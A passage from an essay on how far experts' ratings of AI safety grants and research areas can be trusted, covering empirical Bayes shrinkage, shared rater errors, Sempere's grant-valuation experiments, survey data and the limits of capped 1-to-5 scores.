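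Hesselberg and colleagues also report that stable differences between reviewers account for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement. This doesn't show that general optimism is unimportant in grant review, so it need not contradict the study of papers. They modelled how far each review was from the average, in either direction. If half the reviewers were always one point too harsh and the other half always one point too generous, every reviewer would disagree by a similar amount, and this measure would show hardly any difference between them.

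### Raw estimates are too wide and shrunken ones too narrow

Economists face a similar problem when they compare many schools, hospitals or employers using a noisy estimate for each. Walters describes the usual solution, called empirical Bayes, in three steps. In the case of schools, researchers first estimate each school's effect and its standard error. They then use all the estimates together to work out how much schools really differ. Finally, they combine each school's estimate with what they have learned about schools in general.

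The second step is to subtract the average squared standard error from the variance of the estimates. In the opening example, this would give 0.90 − 0.81 = 0.09 if the funder knew that the error variance was 0.81. The result describes how much the schools differ, not how uncertain anyone is about them.

The third step is shrinkage. If an estimate has reliability r, the best guess is

r × estimate + (1 − r) × overall average

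With a reliability of 0.1, a lead of 1.77 orders of magnitude (59 times the median) shrinks to 0.18 (1.5 times the median).

The shrunken estimates understate how much the agendas differ. Bonhomme and Weidner (2019), in *Posterior Average Effects*, show this with a simple model of teachers who each have several classes. The variance of the raw estimates is the true variance divided by the reliability, and the variance of the shrunken estimates is the true variance multiplied by it. If the true standard deviation is 0.3 and reliability is 0.1, the raw estimates have a standard deviation of 0.95, about three times the true value, and the shrunken ones have a standard deviation of 0.095, about a third of it.

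Astronomers were making this mistake before 1940, according to *Constrained Denoising, Empirical Bayes, and Optimal Transport* (Jaffe, Ignatiadis and Sen, 2025). Arthur Eddington had devised a way to correct noisy measurements of the distances to stars. He later complained that his colleagues were treating the spread of the corrected distances as the spread of the real ones, although it was too narrow by as much as the original spread was too wide.

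In 1984, the statistician Thomas Louis proposed estimates that stay as accurate as possible while having the right overall spread. For normal distributions, this means multiplying each lead by the square root of the reliability:

| Estimate | Multiply the lead by | Standard deviation of the list | Top-rated agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 1 | 0.95 | 59 times the median |
| Right spread | √0.1 = 0.32 | 0.30 | 3.6 times |
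| Shrunken | 0.1 | 0.095 | 1.5 times |

A value of 3.6 times the median is right for the best agenda on the list, whichever that is, but too high for the agenda with the top rating. A funder deciding what to pay for the top-rated agenda should use 1.5 times the median. To judge whether a long search for the best agenda could be worthwhile, the funder should look at the spread of 0.3. The compromise loses some accuracy, but Jaffe and colleagues prove that its average squared error is never more than twice the minimum.

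Their marketing example shows the problem with relying only on shrunken estimates. A company had tested promotional emails on many groups of customers, and the shrunken estimates suggested that the emails worked on almost every group. Estimating the distribution directly showed a second cluster of groups centred on no effect, including some where the emails put customers off. Shrinking the ratings of AI safety agendas could similarly hide harmful ones by pulling their ratings up towards a positive average.

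The spread missing from the shrunken estimates is in the uncertainty around each one. In the case with small true differences, each agenda's true value has a standard deviation of 0.285 around its best guess. By the law of total variance, 0.095² + 0.285² = 0.3². Bonhomme and Weidner therefore recommend averaging the units' full probability distributions, which gives the correct variance, instead of plotting the best guesses.

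Rankings need separate treatment. Shen and Louis (1998), in *Triple‐goal estimates in two‐stage hierarchical models*, point out that the best guesses for individual values can do badly both at ranking the units and at showing their distribution. Ranking the raw estimates instead tends to put the most uncertain units at the top and bottom. Lin, Louis and colleagues (2006), in *Loss Function Based Ranking in Two-Stage, Hierarchical Models*, developed better methods, but found that even the optimal ranks can perform poorly with realistic data. When estimates order two agendas correctly only 60% of the time, a ranking of twenty agendas will be mostly wrong even if it is computed carefully.

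A funder should generally discount high estimates, and discount noisier ones more. A theorem by Willard James and Charles Stein shows that, for three or more equally noisy and unbiased estimates with normal errors, shrinking them towards a common value by a suitable amount reduces the expected total squared error whatever the true values are. Shrinkage can still make individual estimates worse, especially for the agendas furthest from the average, which is a real drawback for a funder hoping for a few outstanding successes. The funder also has to decide which value to shrink towards, since the average AI safety grant and the average charity may be very different.

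### How far to believe an extreme estimate

In *How much do you believe your results?*, the forecasting researcher Eric Neyman (2023) builds a simple model of this kind, in which a government runs trials of 2,000 health interventions. Their true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and each trial adds an independent error with the same standard deviation. Half the variance in the results is then error, so you should expect an intervention that scores 4 to have a true quality of 2. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3, you should expect the true quality to be only a tenth of the result. The opening example has the same three-to-one ratio of error to true dispersion, and the same reliability of 0.1.

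Neyman then mixes 1,000 precise trials with 1,000 noisy ones. Nearly all the highest scores come from the noisy trials, but after shrinkage the ten best bets are almost certain to come from the precise ones. Even if the interventions with noisy trials are better on average by one standard deviation, the best bet usually has a precise trial.

In practice, nobody knows exactly how noisy an estimate is. When Neyman lets the noise vary from trial to trial by an unknown amount, the best guess of an intervention's value rises with its score until the score reaches about 2.8, where the guess is 0.57. Above that, the guess falls, because a higher score is mainly evidence that something went wrong with the trial.

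The same thing can happen with ratings of agendas. Suppose true dispersion is 0.3 and ratings normally have an error of 0.3, but 2% of them contain a blunder that typically throws them off by a factor of 100. An agenda rated at 5 times the median is then probably about 2.2 times as good as the median. An agenda rated at 59 times the median has a 95% chance of being a blunder, and the best guess is that it is only about 1.2 times as good as the median. The risk is plausible, since a wrong input in Hassan's career estimate changed the answer 33-fold.

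In the comments, Fabien Roger simulated other distributions. You can trust the top results if the true values have a heavier tail than the noise, but not at all if the noise has the heavier tail or is simply larger. Another commenter cited a mathematical analysis showing that both patterns hold in the limit of very many studies, though this is weak evidence about a list of twenty.

Roger concludes that you can ignore the correction even when the noise is as much as half the size of the true differences. That threshold is too lenient for estimates on a log scale. With normal distributions, reliability would be 0.8, so an agenda rated at 1,000 times the median would typically be worth about 250 times the median. A funder who skipped the correction would overestimate its value about fourfold.

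In health trials, a very high estimate may usually reflect a real difference rather than error. Averaging over many patients makes a trial's error roughly normal, while the true values of interventions may have a heavy tail. AI safety estimates don't have this protection because they come from multiplying guesses, which gives their errors a heavy tail too, even without blunders.

The forum post *Question* describes a small simulation of 1,000 ordinary charities, 50 in global health and 20 that work on existential risk. The existential risk charities vary most in true quality, and their ratings also have by far the largest errors. In the run shown, the highest-rated charity was the best, but the second was unremarkable and the fourth to sixth did serious harm. A group like this can contain the best option even though its ratings are unreliable.

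Looking back on his post, Neyman doubts that its lessons apply to speculative interventions, because he thinks most estimates of them are partial rather than noisy. If you know an intervention's direct effect exactly and nothing about its indirect effects, your estimate is already the best guess and needs no shrinking. Partial estimates vary less than the true values, while noisy ones vary more. Neyman therefore believes that the best-looking speculative interventions are still better than well-tested ones, although he says he hasn't thought it through.

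How much to correct ratings of AI safety work depends heavily on whether the experts have already discounted their own enthusiasm. If they have, shrinking their numbers again would make the agendas look too similar. If they have written down their first impressions, the numbers need the full correction. Most real ratings are probably somewhere in between.

### What agreement can't show

All of these methods treat whatever the raters have in common as the true value. If everyone makes the same mistake about an agenda, the mistake becomes part of its estimated value, and no amount of averaging removes it. With a shared error for each agenda added to the model, the covariance between two raters' scores across agendas becomes

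covariance = true variance + shared-error variance

as long as the shared errors are unrelated to the true values. The ratings reveal only the sum.

Suppose true dispersion is 0.3 and the errors that all raters share have a standard deviation of 0.5. A funder who averages the ratings of a thousand people will get an almost perfectly stable ranking, and a random-effects analysis will give √(0.09 + 0.25) = 0.58 as the true dispersion. The top agenda will look 12 times as good as the median, but it will typically be only 1.9 times as good.

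The second version of the table with Lena, Marco and Priya contains an error of this kind. Interpretability was worth 50 times as much as evaluations, but Marco put the ratio at 3, and Lena and Priya both put it at one half. All three badly underrated interpretability relative to evaluations, even though they disagreed about plenty of other things. The actual values had a log10 standard deviation of 0.85, but the random-effects estimate was zero, so shared errors can hide real differences as well as make differences appear where there are none.

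Raters in a small field can share errors for many reasons. They read the same papers, talk to each other and often take their views from the same few people. Even if they never met, they would be working from the same limited evidence. The "lens model" used in psychology splits a person's errors of judgement into those that come from using the available clues inconsistently and those that come from clues that are only loosely related to the truth. *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* explains that the model defines these errors by comparing judgements with the true state. Better raters can reduce the inconsistency, but weak clues affect everyone who uses them.

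A shared error can persist across repeated measurements. If one school enrols more able pupils than another, its test results will be better every year. Walters notes that comparing schools this way confuses the school's effect with its intake, so economists adjust for pupils' backgrounds and earlier results. Similarly, an AI safety agenda might get high ratings from everyone because its researchers are unusually talented or its plans are unusually well described, but nobody has an equivalent of pupils' earlier results with which to adjust those ratings.

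Recruiting raters from different backgrounds helps because an error common to one community then shows up as disagreement between that community and the others. But people from different backgrounds can still share a false assumption, such as one about how fast AI will improve.

Low agreement can also hide real differences when raters know different things. Suppose an agenda's value on a log scale is the sum of its technical promise and its chance of being adopted by companies, which are independent and each have a standard deviation of 0.5. One rater understands only the technology and another understands only the companies, and each rates that half with perfect accuracy. Their ratings won't correlate, so a random-effects model will treat their knowledge as taste and estimate the true dispersion as zero. The true dispersion is 0.71, and a funder who added the two ratings instead of averaging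 them would know every agenda's value exactly.

Separating shared errors from true value requires comparing the ratings with results. The results can be noisy, provided that the luck in them is unrelated to the ratings. Researchers could take many pairs of agendas where the raters thought one was ten times as good as the other, and measure the typical ratio between their results. A ratio of about 1.3 would mean the ratings have a reliability of 0.1, while a ratio of about 8 would mean a reliability of 0.9.

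## What do experts' valuations of AI safety grants show?

Few people have published valuations of individual AI safety grants. The most detailed set comes from the 2022 experiment that ended with Sempere's estimate for GovAI. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, six researchers valued the nine AI safety grants of more than $10,000 that Open Philanthropy made in 2018, totaling about $4.1 million. Most of the researchers valued each grant several times by different methods, so we can see how often they contradicted themselves as well as each other.

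Sempere chose friends and colleagues whose judgement he trusted and who knew the field. He asked them to value each grant with hindsight, counting only what happened because of Open Philanthropy's funding. A good project could therefore score low if it would have been funded anyway.

The participants first used an app to compare two grants at a time, giving a 90% range for how many times as valuable one was as the other. Then they filled in a tree, in which they compared each grant with a reference grant of the same type and compared the reference grants with a larger unit, one year of work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. After seeing both sets of results side by side, they gave a best guess. About a month later they spent an hour discussing the grants and then divided roughly 100 points of value among them. One person used only the app before the discussion, and another read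 the notes instead of attending.

### One participant's twenty comparisons

Sempere also published one participant's answers to the app, with a range and a short reason for each of 20 comparisons. The table gives the values that best fit the midpoints of those ranges on a log scale. Ought, a non-profit that studied how AI could help people reason, has a value of 1. The amount for the two scholarships comes from Open Philanthropy.

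| Grant | Amount | Value to this participant |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford University, global politics of AI (GovAI) | $429,770 | 1,100 |
| Scholarships for Michael Cohen and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov | about $159,000 | 170 |
| Open Phil AI Fellowship, 2018 class | $1,135,000 | 160 |
| AI Impacts, general support | $100,000 | 38 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, retraining programme | $150,000 | 3.5 |
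| Ought, general support | $525,000 | 1 |
| Wilson Center, AI policy seminars | $400,000 | 0.5 |
| UC Berkeley, AI safety research | $1,145,000 | 0.4 |
| Stanford University, machine learning security | $100,000 | 0.1 |

The GovAI grant is estimated to be about 8,000 times as valuable as the Stanford one and accounts for three quarters of the total value. The log10 standard deviation of the values is 1.4, compared with a maximum of 1.13 in Todd's main datasets. Per dollar, the best grant is still about 7,500 times as good as the worst, although the Berkeley grant then ranks last.

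The participant gave little explanation for these numbers. They valued GovAI at 100 to 1,000 times as much as Ought because "GovAI is doing cool stuff, Ought not so much". They valued AI Impacts at 50 to 200 times as much as Ought, partly because its work was more useful for their own research. They explained their comparison between Ought and the Wilson Center only as "Unclear".

A typical answer misses the best fit by a factor of about 2.8. That is small beside the differences between the grants, so this person wasn't answering at random. But the errors build up when you multiply several answers together. The app's figures give four different values for the GovAI grant relative to Ought, depending on which comparisons you use:

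| Route from Ought to GovAI | GovAI's value relative to Ought | Result using the bottom of every range |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 404 times | 100 times |
| Through AI Impacts | 4,300 times | 1,000 times |
| Through the fellowship | 8,100 times | 2,000 times |
| Through AI Impacts, then the fellowship | 50,000 times | 10,000 times |

The direct range stopped at 1,000. On the longest route, even the most cautious reading of every answer gives ten times that.

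Participants' answers had also been inconsistent a few months earlier. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere (2022) asked six people, at least four of whom also took part in the later experiment, to compare 15 pieces of research, ranging from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. Misha Yagudin's step-by-step answers implied that one item was 400 times as valuable as another, but he said 33 times when he compared the two directly. Gavin Leech paid particular attention to consistency and mostly achieved it, but for one pair of items, one route through his comparisons gave a ratio of 10 and another gave 50,000.

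In Yagudin's case and in the table, combining the small steps gives a bigger gap than the direct comparison does. This may be because people hesitate to write down very large numbers but don't mind saying "ten times better" several times in a row. If so, comparing neighbouring pairs in a survey will give larger differences between grants than comparing the extremes directly.

The software can widen the gaps further because it records each range by its mean instead of its middle, which is the same problem with average ratios described earlier. The participant gave a range of 0.1 to 10 for Ought's value relative to the Wilson Center's. The middle of that range is 1, but the app recorded Ought as 2.7 times as valuable. For the two scholarships relative to GovAI, the range was 0.01 to 10. Its middle makes GovAI about three times as valuable, while its mean makes the scholarships 2.9 times as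 valuable, so the software ranked the scholarships first.

An early results file from Sempere, apparently for the same participant, lists means from 0.04 for Stanford to 1.5 million for the scholarships, a 34-million-fold gap. These means average over as many as 5,243 chains of comparisons for a single grant. The change log of Sempere's *Utility Tools* (2022) records a fix to an aggregation bug four days later, so the figures are unreliable. But someone who saw only that file would have concluded that the participant thought the grants' values differed by thousands of times more than the original answers support.

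### The same person with two methods

Five participants valued all nine grants with both the app and the tree, which gives 45 pairs of ranges. In 19 of those pairs, the two ranges didn't overlap. For example, a person's range for a grant might be 10 to 100 with one method and 500 to 1,000 with the other.

If two ranges don't overlap, at least one must miss the true value. So at least 19 of the 90 ranges were wrong, when 90% ranges should miss only about nine times. If a person's two methods had independent errors and equally wide, calibrated ranges, only about 2% of pairs would fail to overlap, which is one pair out of 45 rather than 19.

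One researcher had six failures out of nine, and another had only one. Four of the five researchers contradicted themselves about the Stanford grant. Some of these failures probably have a common cause, because a single bad comparison with a reference grant in the tree shifts the estimated value of every grant measured against it.

Sempere thinks the ranges were generally too narrow, with many spanning only one order of magnitude. His question may be partly responsible, since he doesn't remember making clear whether people should estimate a grant's actual value or its expected value. If a research direction has an 80% chance of being useless, someone estimating its expected value might multiply its potential value by 0.2 and give a narrow range around the result, while someone estimating its actual value should give a range from zero to its full potential value. Their ranges could differ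 this much even if they agreed completely about the research.

### Similar rankings, different gaps

Before the discussion, many participants' best guesses gave most of the value to one grant and almost none to several others, though participants disagreed about whether any of the grants had done harm. Researcher 4 gave GovAI 71% of the total and the two scholarships 21.2%, which left 7.8% for the other seven grants.

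Those are shares of value, but funders care about value per dollar. In this estimate, GovAI was 3.3 times as valuable as the scholarships but cost 2.7 times as much, so it was only about 1.2 times as cost-effective. It was still about 75 times as cost-effective as the other seven grants together.

People can agree about which projects are best but disagree about how much better they are. In the earlier experiment with research papers, Sempere found that the six participants put the items in fairly similar orders. (Linch Zhang ranked one of his own posts higher than the other participants did, but his ranking of another was at the low end.) However, Fin Moorhouse thought the best item was worth about 100,000 times as much as the worst (5.1 orders of magnitude), while Leech thought it was worth about 4 trillion times as much (12.6 orders of magnitude). The average was 7.6 orders of magnitude.

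If Leech's scale were simply a stretched version of Moorhouse's, a hundredfold difference to Moorhouse would be almost a 90,000-fold difference to Leech. The variance model doesn't capture this kind of disagreement well, because it assumes that people differ in how optimistic they are overall or in which agendas they like. Such disagreement also means that two people could rank agendas identically but disagree about whether some are thousands of times better than others.

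The 15 items were deliberately very different, so the spread of 7.6 orders of magnitude is weak evidence of how much value varies within a realistic set of grant proposals. Sempere had hoped that the pooled answers could serve as a unit of research value for forecasts and funding decisions, but the inconsistencies made him more sceptical of both the individual and the combined estimates.

### What the discussion changed

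After the discussion, the six participants gave new ranges for the value of the GovAI grant, on a scale where all nine grants add up to about 100. From narrowest to widest, the ranges were 48 to 90, −16 to 54, 41 to 124, 20 to 180, 23 to 233 (an 80% range) and 0.1 to 1,000. All six include the values from 48 to 54, and Sempere calls the final estimates "fairly concordant".

Overlapping ranges are weak evidence of agreement, because a range as wide as 0.1 to 1,000 overlaps with nearly everyone else's. One expert was sure of GovAI's share to within a factor of two, another was unsure by a factor of 10,000, and a third thought the grant might have done harm.

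Dividing 100 points among the grants also hides disagreement. Suppose one person gives the best grant 50 points and another gives it 95. Their scores for that grant differ by less than a factor of two, but their totals for the other eight, 50 and 5 points, differ by a factor of ten.

Comparing this agreement with the 19 earlier failures doesn't show that the discussion helped, because the failures were between one person's answers to two methods and the later overlaps were between different people. Just before the discussion, participants gave their best guesses as single numbers, so nobody can check whether ranges would have overlapped then. Participants also accidentally gave means before the discussion and medians after it. For a range as wide as 0.1 to 1,000, the mean is about 50 times the median. At least one answer also seems careless, since a reader noticed that one participant had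 a range of 250 to 320 for the fellowship but a median of 35.

If the estimates did move closer together, Sempere suggests this may be because participants learned the same facts from each other, or because they gave in to social pressure and groupthink. He regards the convergence as a weak sign of accuracy, citing Aumann's agreement theorem, under which rational people who start from the same beliefs can't go on disagreeing once each knows what the other thinks. Participants could also have improved their estimates by deferring to whoever knew a particular grant best.

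The set-up made conformity easy, though. The participants were all friends or colleagues of the organiser and had all received his briefing on the grants, which included some of his own opinions. One of them said afterwards that the convergence came mostly from common sense and from people moving points between grants, not from the pairwise comparisons. The person who only read the notes faced less pressure to conform. If Sempere listed the ranges in order of researcher, that person gave 48 to 90, the narrowest range of the six and close to the middle of most of the others. Shared information explains this slightly better than pressure in the room does, but it is only one person's estimate for one grant.

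Agreement reached this way also makes averaging less useful. If a discussion leaves the raters' errors correlated at 0.8, averaging six ratings removes only about 17% of the error variance, compared with 83% if the errors were independent. It would therefore be better to collect ratings before anyone talks and keep them. Sempere had proposed something similar after the first experiment, with participants making their own answers consistent before they compared them. He also suggests having a separate group value the same grants. That would show whether the result depends on who took part in the discussion, although a second group from the same community could share the first one's mistakes.

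### Fifty readers and a unit of one researcher

The blogger Scott Alexander collected a larger but less detailed set of valuations. For *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* (2024), he asked readers with experience in AI alignment, especially in grantmaking, how much they valued various goods. He received 61 responses and kept 50. Most of the 11 he rejected had failed a question that checked whether respondents understood the task.

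Everything was priced in units of one extra technical alignment researcher graduating from a programme like MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. One of the goods was $1 million for a smart grantmaker who shares the respondent's values. The median respondent thought this was worth eight researchers, or $125,000 each. Alexander warns that this median came from a wide range of estimates. Commenters worked out ratios between the medians, and these imply the following values:

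| Good | Median value, in researchers |
|---|---|
| Typical policy person | 0.7 |
| Typical technical researcher | 1 |
| AI journalist | 1.2 |
| Good video explainer | 2 |
| Technical AI academic | 5 |
| $1 million for a good grantmaker | 8 |
| Extraordinary policy person | 15 |
| 5-point improvement in a big AI company's safety orientation | 20 |
| 5-point improvement in US AI policy | 65 |

The highest median is 93 times the lowest, but this isn't a 93-fold difference in cost-effectiveness. A ten-point improvement in policy would presumably have scored higher than a five-point one, and nobody knows what either would cost. The medians also don't show how far apart the individual answers were.

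The answers look odd where someone does know a price. A commenter who apparently works for MATS wrote that adding one person to a cohort costs only a fourth or a fifth of $100,000, or $20,000 to $25,000. At that price, a good grantmaker could buy 40 to 50 extra places with $1 million, yet the median respondent valued the money at only eight researchers.

Other commenters suggested that the next person admitted may be weaker than the average graduate, and that most participants arrive after dozens or hundreds of hours of study that somebody else has paid for. The MATS commenter doubted that the next person is much weaker, because mentors choose by different criteria and rarely compete for the same candidates. It was also unclear whether "creating" a researcher meant only the final training or everything that led up to it. The difference between those two readings could easily explain a fivefold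 gap, even if everyone agreed on what researchers are worth.

The item on US policy caused the biggest argument. One commenter found it absurd that respondents would trade a 5-point improvement in the AI policy of the world's most powerful government for 32.5 good video explainers or 13 academics. Another replied that "5%" was badly defined. This commenter thought the most natural reading was 5% of the government's existing competence on AI risk, which was close to zero, so the improvement would be easy to achieve. They expected any clarification to change their own estimate a lot, and thought that disagreement about the item would always turn into an argument over definitions.

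The survey did define it. Alexander asked respondents to imagine the range of possible US AI policies, ordered from worst to best by their own standards, and to shift its centre from the 50th percentile to the 55th without changing its spread. After reading this definition, the second commenter still preferred the videos, because they didn't think policies near the middle of the range differed much.

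People who understand the definition the same way can still disagree about how much policy matters. If policies follow a bell curve, moving from the 50th to the 55th percentile is a shift of about 0.13 standard deviations. Someone who thinks a shift of one standard deviation changes the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points should value the item at 1.3 points, while someone who thinks it changes the risk by 1 point should value the item at a tenth of that, 0.13 points.

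Other items remained vague because no definition clarified them. "Technical AI academic" could mean only professors or also doctoral students, and respondents could read some items as one year of work or as a whole career. The MATS commenter said people who fit the survey's description of an exceptional technical researcher might differ in impact by more than four orders of magnitude. Two respondents' valuations could therefore differ 10,000-fold because they pictured different people, even if they agreed on the value of each person.

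Another commenter analysed the answers and found them fairly coherent. Once the commenter dropped two items that Alexander had added partway through, support for policy and think tanks went together, as did support for outreach and support for technical work. If confusion about wording explained most of the variation, someone's answer about think tanks wouldn't help much in predicting their answer on policy. The choice of unit probably isn't the cause either, because a low opinion of technical researchers would raise someone's valuations of everything else at once, which would tend to produce one big cluster instead of several.

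The commenter added that coherent answers needn't be correct, since a person who overrates policy work will overrate think tanks too. In the variance model, these clusters are particular taste, and they suggest that much of the disagreement was about the worth of whole types of work. Alexander tried splitting the responses by policy and technical experience, and weighting them by experience and by his trust in the respondents. Neither changed the answers enough to interest him, so professional background doesn't seem to explain the tastes.

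### Grants without valuations

Both datasets are small and old for this field. At most eight people took part in Sempere's two experiments, and the nine grants he studied add up to less than half a percent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit this year. Comparable valuations of individual grants from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find.

The funding platform Manifund gives selected experts, called regrantors, their own budgets and publishes what they fund. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants worth $5.1 million in total, including 146 made between April 2025 and June 2026. Twelve of the 20 best-funded projects from that period had money from more than one regrantor, so the grant amounts might seem usable as ratings.

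Five people gave grants of $200,000, $100,000, $50,000, $10,000 and $5,000 to Forethought, which researches how to prepare for superintelligent AI. The largest grant was 40 times the smallest, but the smallest came from Ryan Kidd, who makes many small grants and gave no project more than about $20,000 at a time. Four regrantors each gave exactly $10,000 to Transluce, a group working on public oversight of AI, probably more because $10,000 is a round number than because they agreed on the group's value. Richard Ngo gave $100,000 to Apart Research, which trains new AI safety researchers, and Sempere himself gave it $50, but this doesn't show that Ngo thought it 2,000 times as valuable as Sempere did.

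The reasons they give are more informative, partly because they show how little of this judgement is independent. Joel Becker, who gave $150,000 to an Australian research group called Lyptus, described his view as "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues". Thomas Larsen backed one project after asking several people he trusted and hearing only praise. Consulting trusted people is a sensible way to choose grants, but it means several regrantors' support for a project may rest on the same few opinions.

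Collecting new valuations wouldn't take much time. Sempere estimated that his experiment took 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant, including his own time. He thought that the equivalent of 0.5 to 2 full-time workers could cover all the 300 to 1,000 grants that effective altruist funders were then making each year.

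## What do ratings of AI safety research areas show?

Sempere's participants took hours to value nine grants. Surveys of whole research areas reach more people and cover more options, but their questions are much simpler, and respondents usually give each area a score from 1 to 5. A funder can use these scores to see which areas specialists favour and how much they agree. It is much harder to tell from them whether the best area is twice or a thousand times as good as a typical one.

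### Fifty-three specialists and 105 areas

The broadest survey of this kind covers only technical research. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Each respondent chose the categories that matched their expertise and rated their agreement with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

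The first statement, which measured importance, was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second, which measured tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. The researchers multiplied the two average scores and called the product "promise". They left out 29 areas with two or fewer ratings on either question, leaving 76.

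| Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Oversight of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Detecting hidden capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| Access control for AI models | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 |
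| Mathematics of how training finds solutions | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

The first and last rows are the highest- and lowest-rated areas in the whole list, so promise varies by a factor of about 4.6. Evaluations and monitoring scored highest, and the theory of deep learning scored lowest. Several kinds of security work scored high on importance but low on tractability, because respondents doubted that $10 million would achieve much.

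Oversight of AI agents, which means building tools to track what autonomous AI systems do, is one of the areas where specialists agreed most, with a variance of 0.50 across nine importance ratings. Feature and circuit analysis, which tries to work out what the parts inside a model do, has an average rating of 3.43 and a variance of 2.95 across seven ratings. The seven scores must therefore have been either 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1 or 5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1. Four or five of the specialists thought the area important, two or three thought it wasn't, and nobody gave it a 3, the score closest to the average.

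### A rough calculation of rater error

The variance model from grant review also applies to these averages, but only roughly. The 76 average importance ratings have a variance of about 0.44, which includes both real differences and error. The error variance in an average is the variance among the raters' scores divided by the number of raters.

O'Brien and colleagues published variances only for the five areas with the most agreement and the ten with the least. The table below uses two plausible assumptions about the variances of the other 61, so its results are a range that depends on those assumptions, not an estimate.

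| | Less error | More error |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed variance among an area's raters | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Assumed raters per area | 6 | 5 |
| Error variance in an area's average | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Share of the 0.44 that is error | about 40% | about 70% |
| Standard deviation of true importance, in points | 0.52 | 0.37 |

If all 76 areas had the average published variance of the five areas with the most agreement, the share of error would be about 18%. With the average for the ten areas with the least agreement, it would be about 89%. Neither average is realistic for the whole list, but the gap shows how much the estimate depends on the missing variances.

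Under the table's assumptions, the survey's averages have a reliability of roughly 0.3 to 0.6. This is similar to or somewhat lower than the reliability of the averages used by Norwegian grant funders, which was 0.50 to 0.65.

The areas with the fewest raters are mostly near the top or bottom of the list. Eight areas had only three importance ratings, and they rank 1st, 2nd, 12th, 68th, 70th, 74th, 75th and 76th on promise. Noise alone would push some of them there, but it probably isn't the only cause. Four of the eight are the deep learning theory areas. The same three people may have rated all four, and abstract theory quite plausibly does less than other work to prevent a disaster.

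Shrinking the averages toward the overall importance average of 3.82 changes the order at the top, putting oversight of agents ahead of forecasting new abilities under both sets of assumptions. Under the first set, the best guess for forecasting new abilities falls from 5.00 to 4.35, while the best guess for oversight of agents falls only from 4.67 to 4.42, because it had nine raters instead of three. Under the second set, forecasting new abilities falls to 4.07 and oversight of agents to 4.20.

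The calculation doesn't account for errors that an area's raters share, such as overrating their own field out of enthusiasm. O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check for this because the survey was anonymous. The low scores for deep learning theory suggest that respondents didn't automatically rate their own fields highly, although some fields may have more enthusiastic members than others.

### Why a score of 5 hides the best areas

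Even if one of the 76 areas were 10,000 times as valuable as the rest, its promise score could be no higher than 25, which it gets if a respondent strongly agrees with both statements. Dozens of ordinary good areas would score between 15 and 20, so the exceptional one would look only slightly better. A survey with capped scores can't show that a few areas are far more valuable than the rest.

The wording makes this worse, because someone who thinks an area would cut the risk of severe harm by 10% can strongly agree that the cut is significant, and so can someone who thinks it would cut the risk by 90%. The threshold of 100 deaths is also very low compared with the catastrophes that many people in the field worry about, so an area that would prevent a single industrial accident and one that would prevent human extinction could both get a 5. The score mostly measures how confident people are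 that an area's benefits pass a threshold, rather than how large those benefits are.

The scale is also ordinal, which means that a 4 is better than a 3 but nobody has defined how much better. Averaging and multiplying the scores treats every step as the same size. If each step stood for a fixed multiple of value instead, you would add the importance and tractability scores to find how many steps apart two areas are. The top and bottom areas are 4.9 steps apart in total. Here is what that would mean for the difference in value between them:

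| How the scores are read | Top area compared with bottom area |
|---|---|
| Scores multiplied, as published | 4.6 times |
| Each step doubles the value | 30 times |
| Each step triples the value | 220 times |
| Each step multiplies the value by ten | about 80,000 times |

The respondents' answers fit all four readings, so they don't show whether research areas are fairly similar in value, as the first reading suggests, or enormously different, as the last suggests.

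Because 28% of the areas dropped out, the list may lack the few that matter most. The missing areas include everything on privacy, fairness and accountability, and tests of whether AI can automate AI research, which has become a much more pressing subject since the survey closed.

### A scale with tenfold steps

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports an exercise run by the security company Irregular and the research organisation RAND. Fourteen experts from industry, government and civil society met at a workshop and scored 68 possible projects for importance from 1 to 5. The researchers then converted the scores to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, based on the wording of the scoring guide, so a 5 is worth ten times as much as a 4, and a 1 counts as harm.

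Seven other experts scored how much effort each project would take, and the researchers counted how many serious efforts already existed. They combined the three as follows:

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The last term assumes that all efforts at a project, including the new one, share the credit equally. "Effort" covers coordination and difficulty as well as money.

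| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Public hub of AI security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 |
| Audits of AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Risk management framework for AI agents | 33.14 | 0.84 |
| National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Confidential computing for AI | 42.73 | 0.02 |

Confidential computing uses special hardware to protect a model and its data while they are in use. It ranks fourth among the projects in importance. The hub ranks far lower in importance but is rated about 100 times as cost-effective. Audits are the only project in the top ten for both importance and cost-effectiveness. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes the cost-effective projects as mostly shared foundations, while the important ones tend to need governments, large institutions or deep technical research.

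Since the hub scores lower on importance, its entire lead comes from the formula's denominator, which differs between the two projects by a factor of about 500. Some of that difference is surely real, because a website of guides is far cheaper than new secure hardware. But a funder can build the hub only once. A foundation with $100 million to spend would soon run out of similar projects, so the hundredfold lead doesn't mean that moving the money would do a hundred times as much good.

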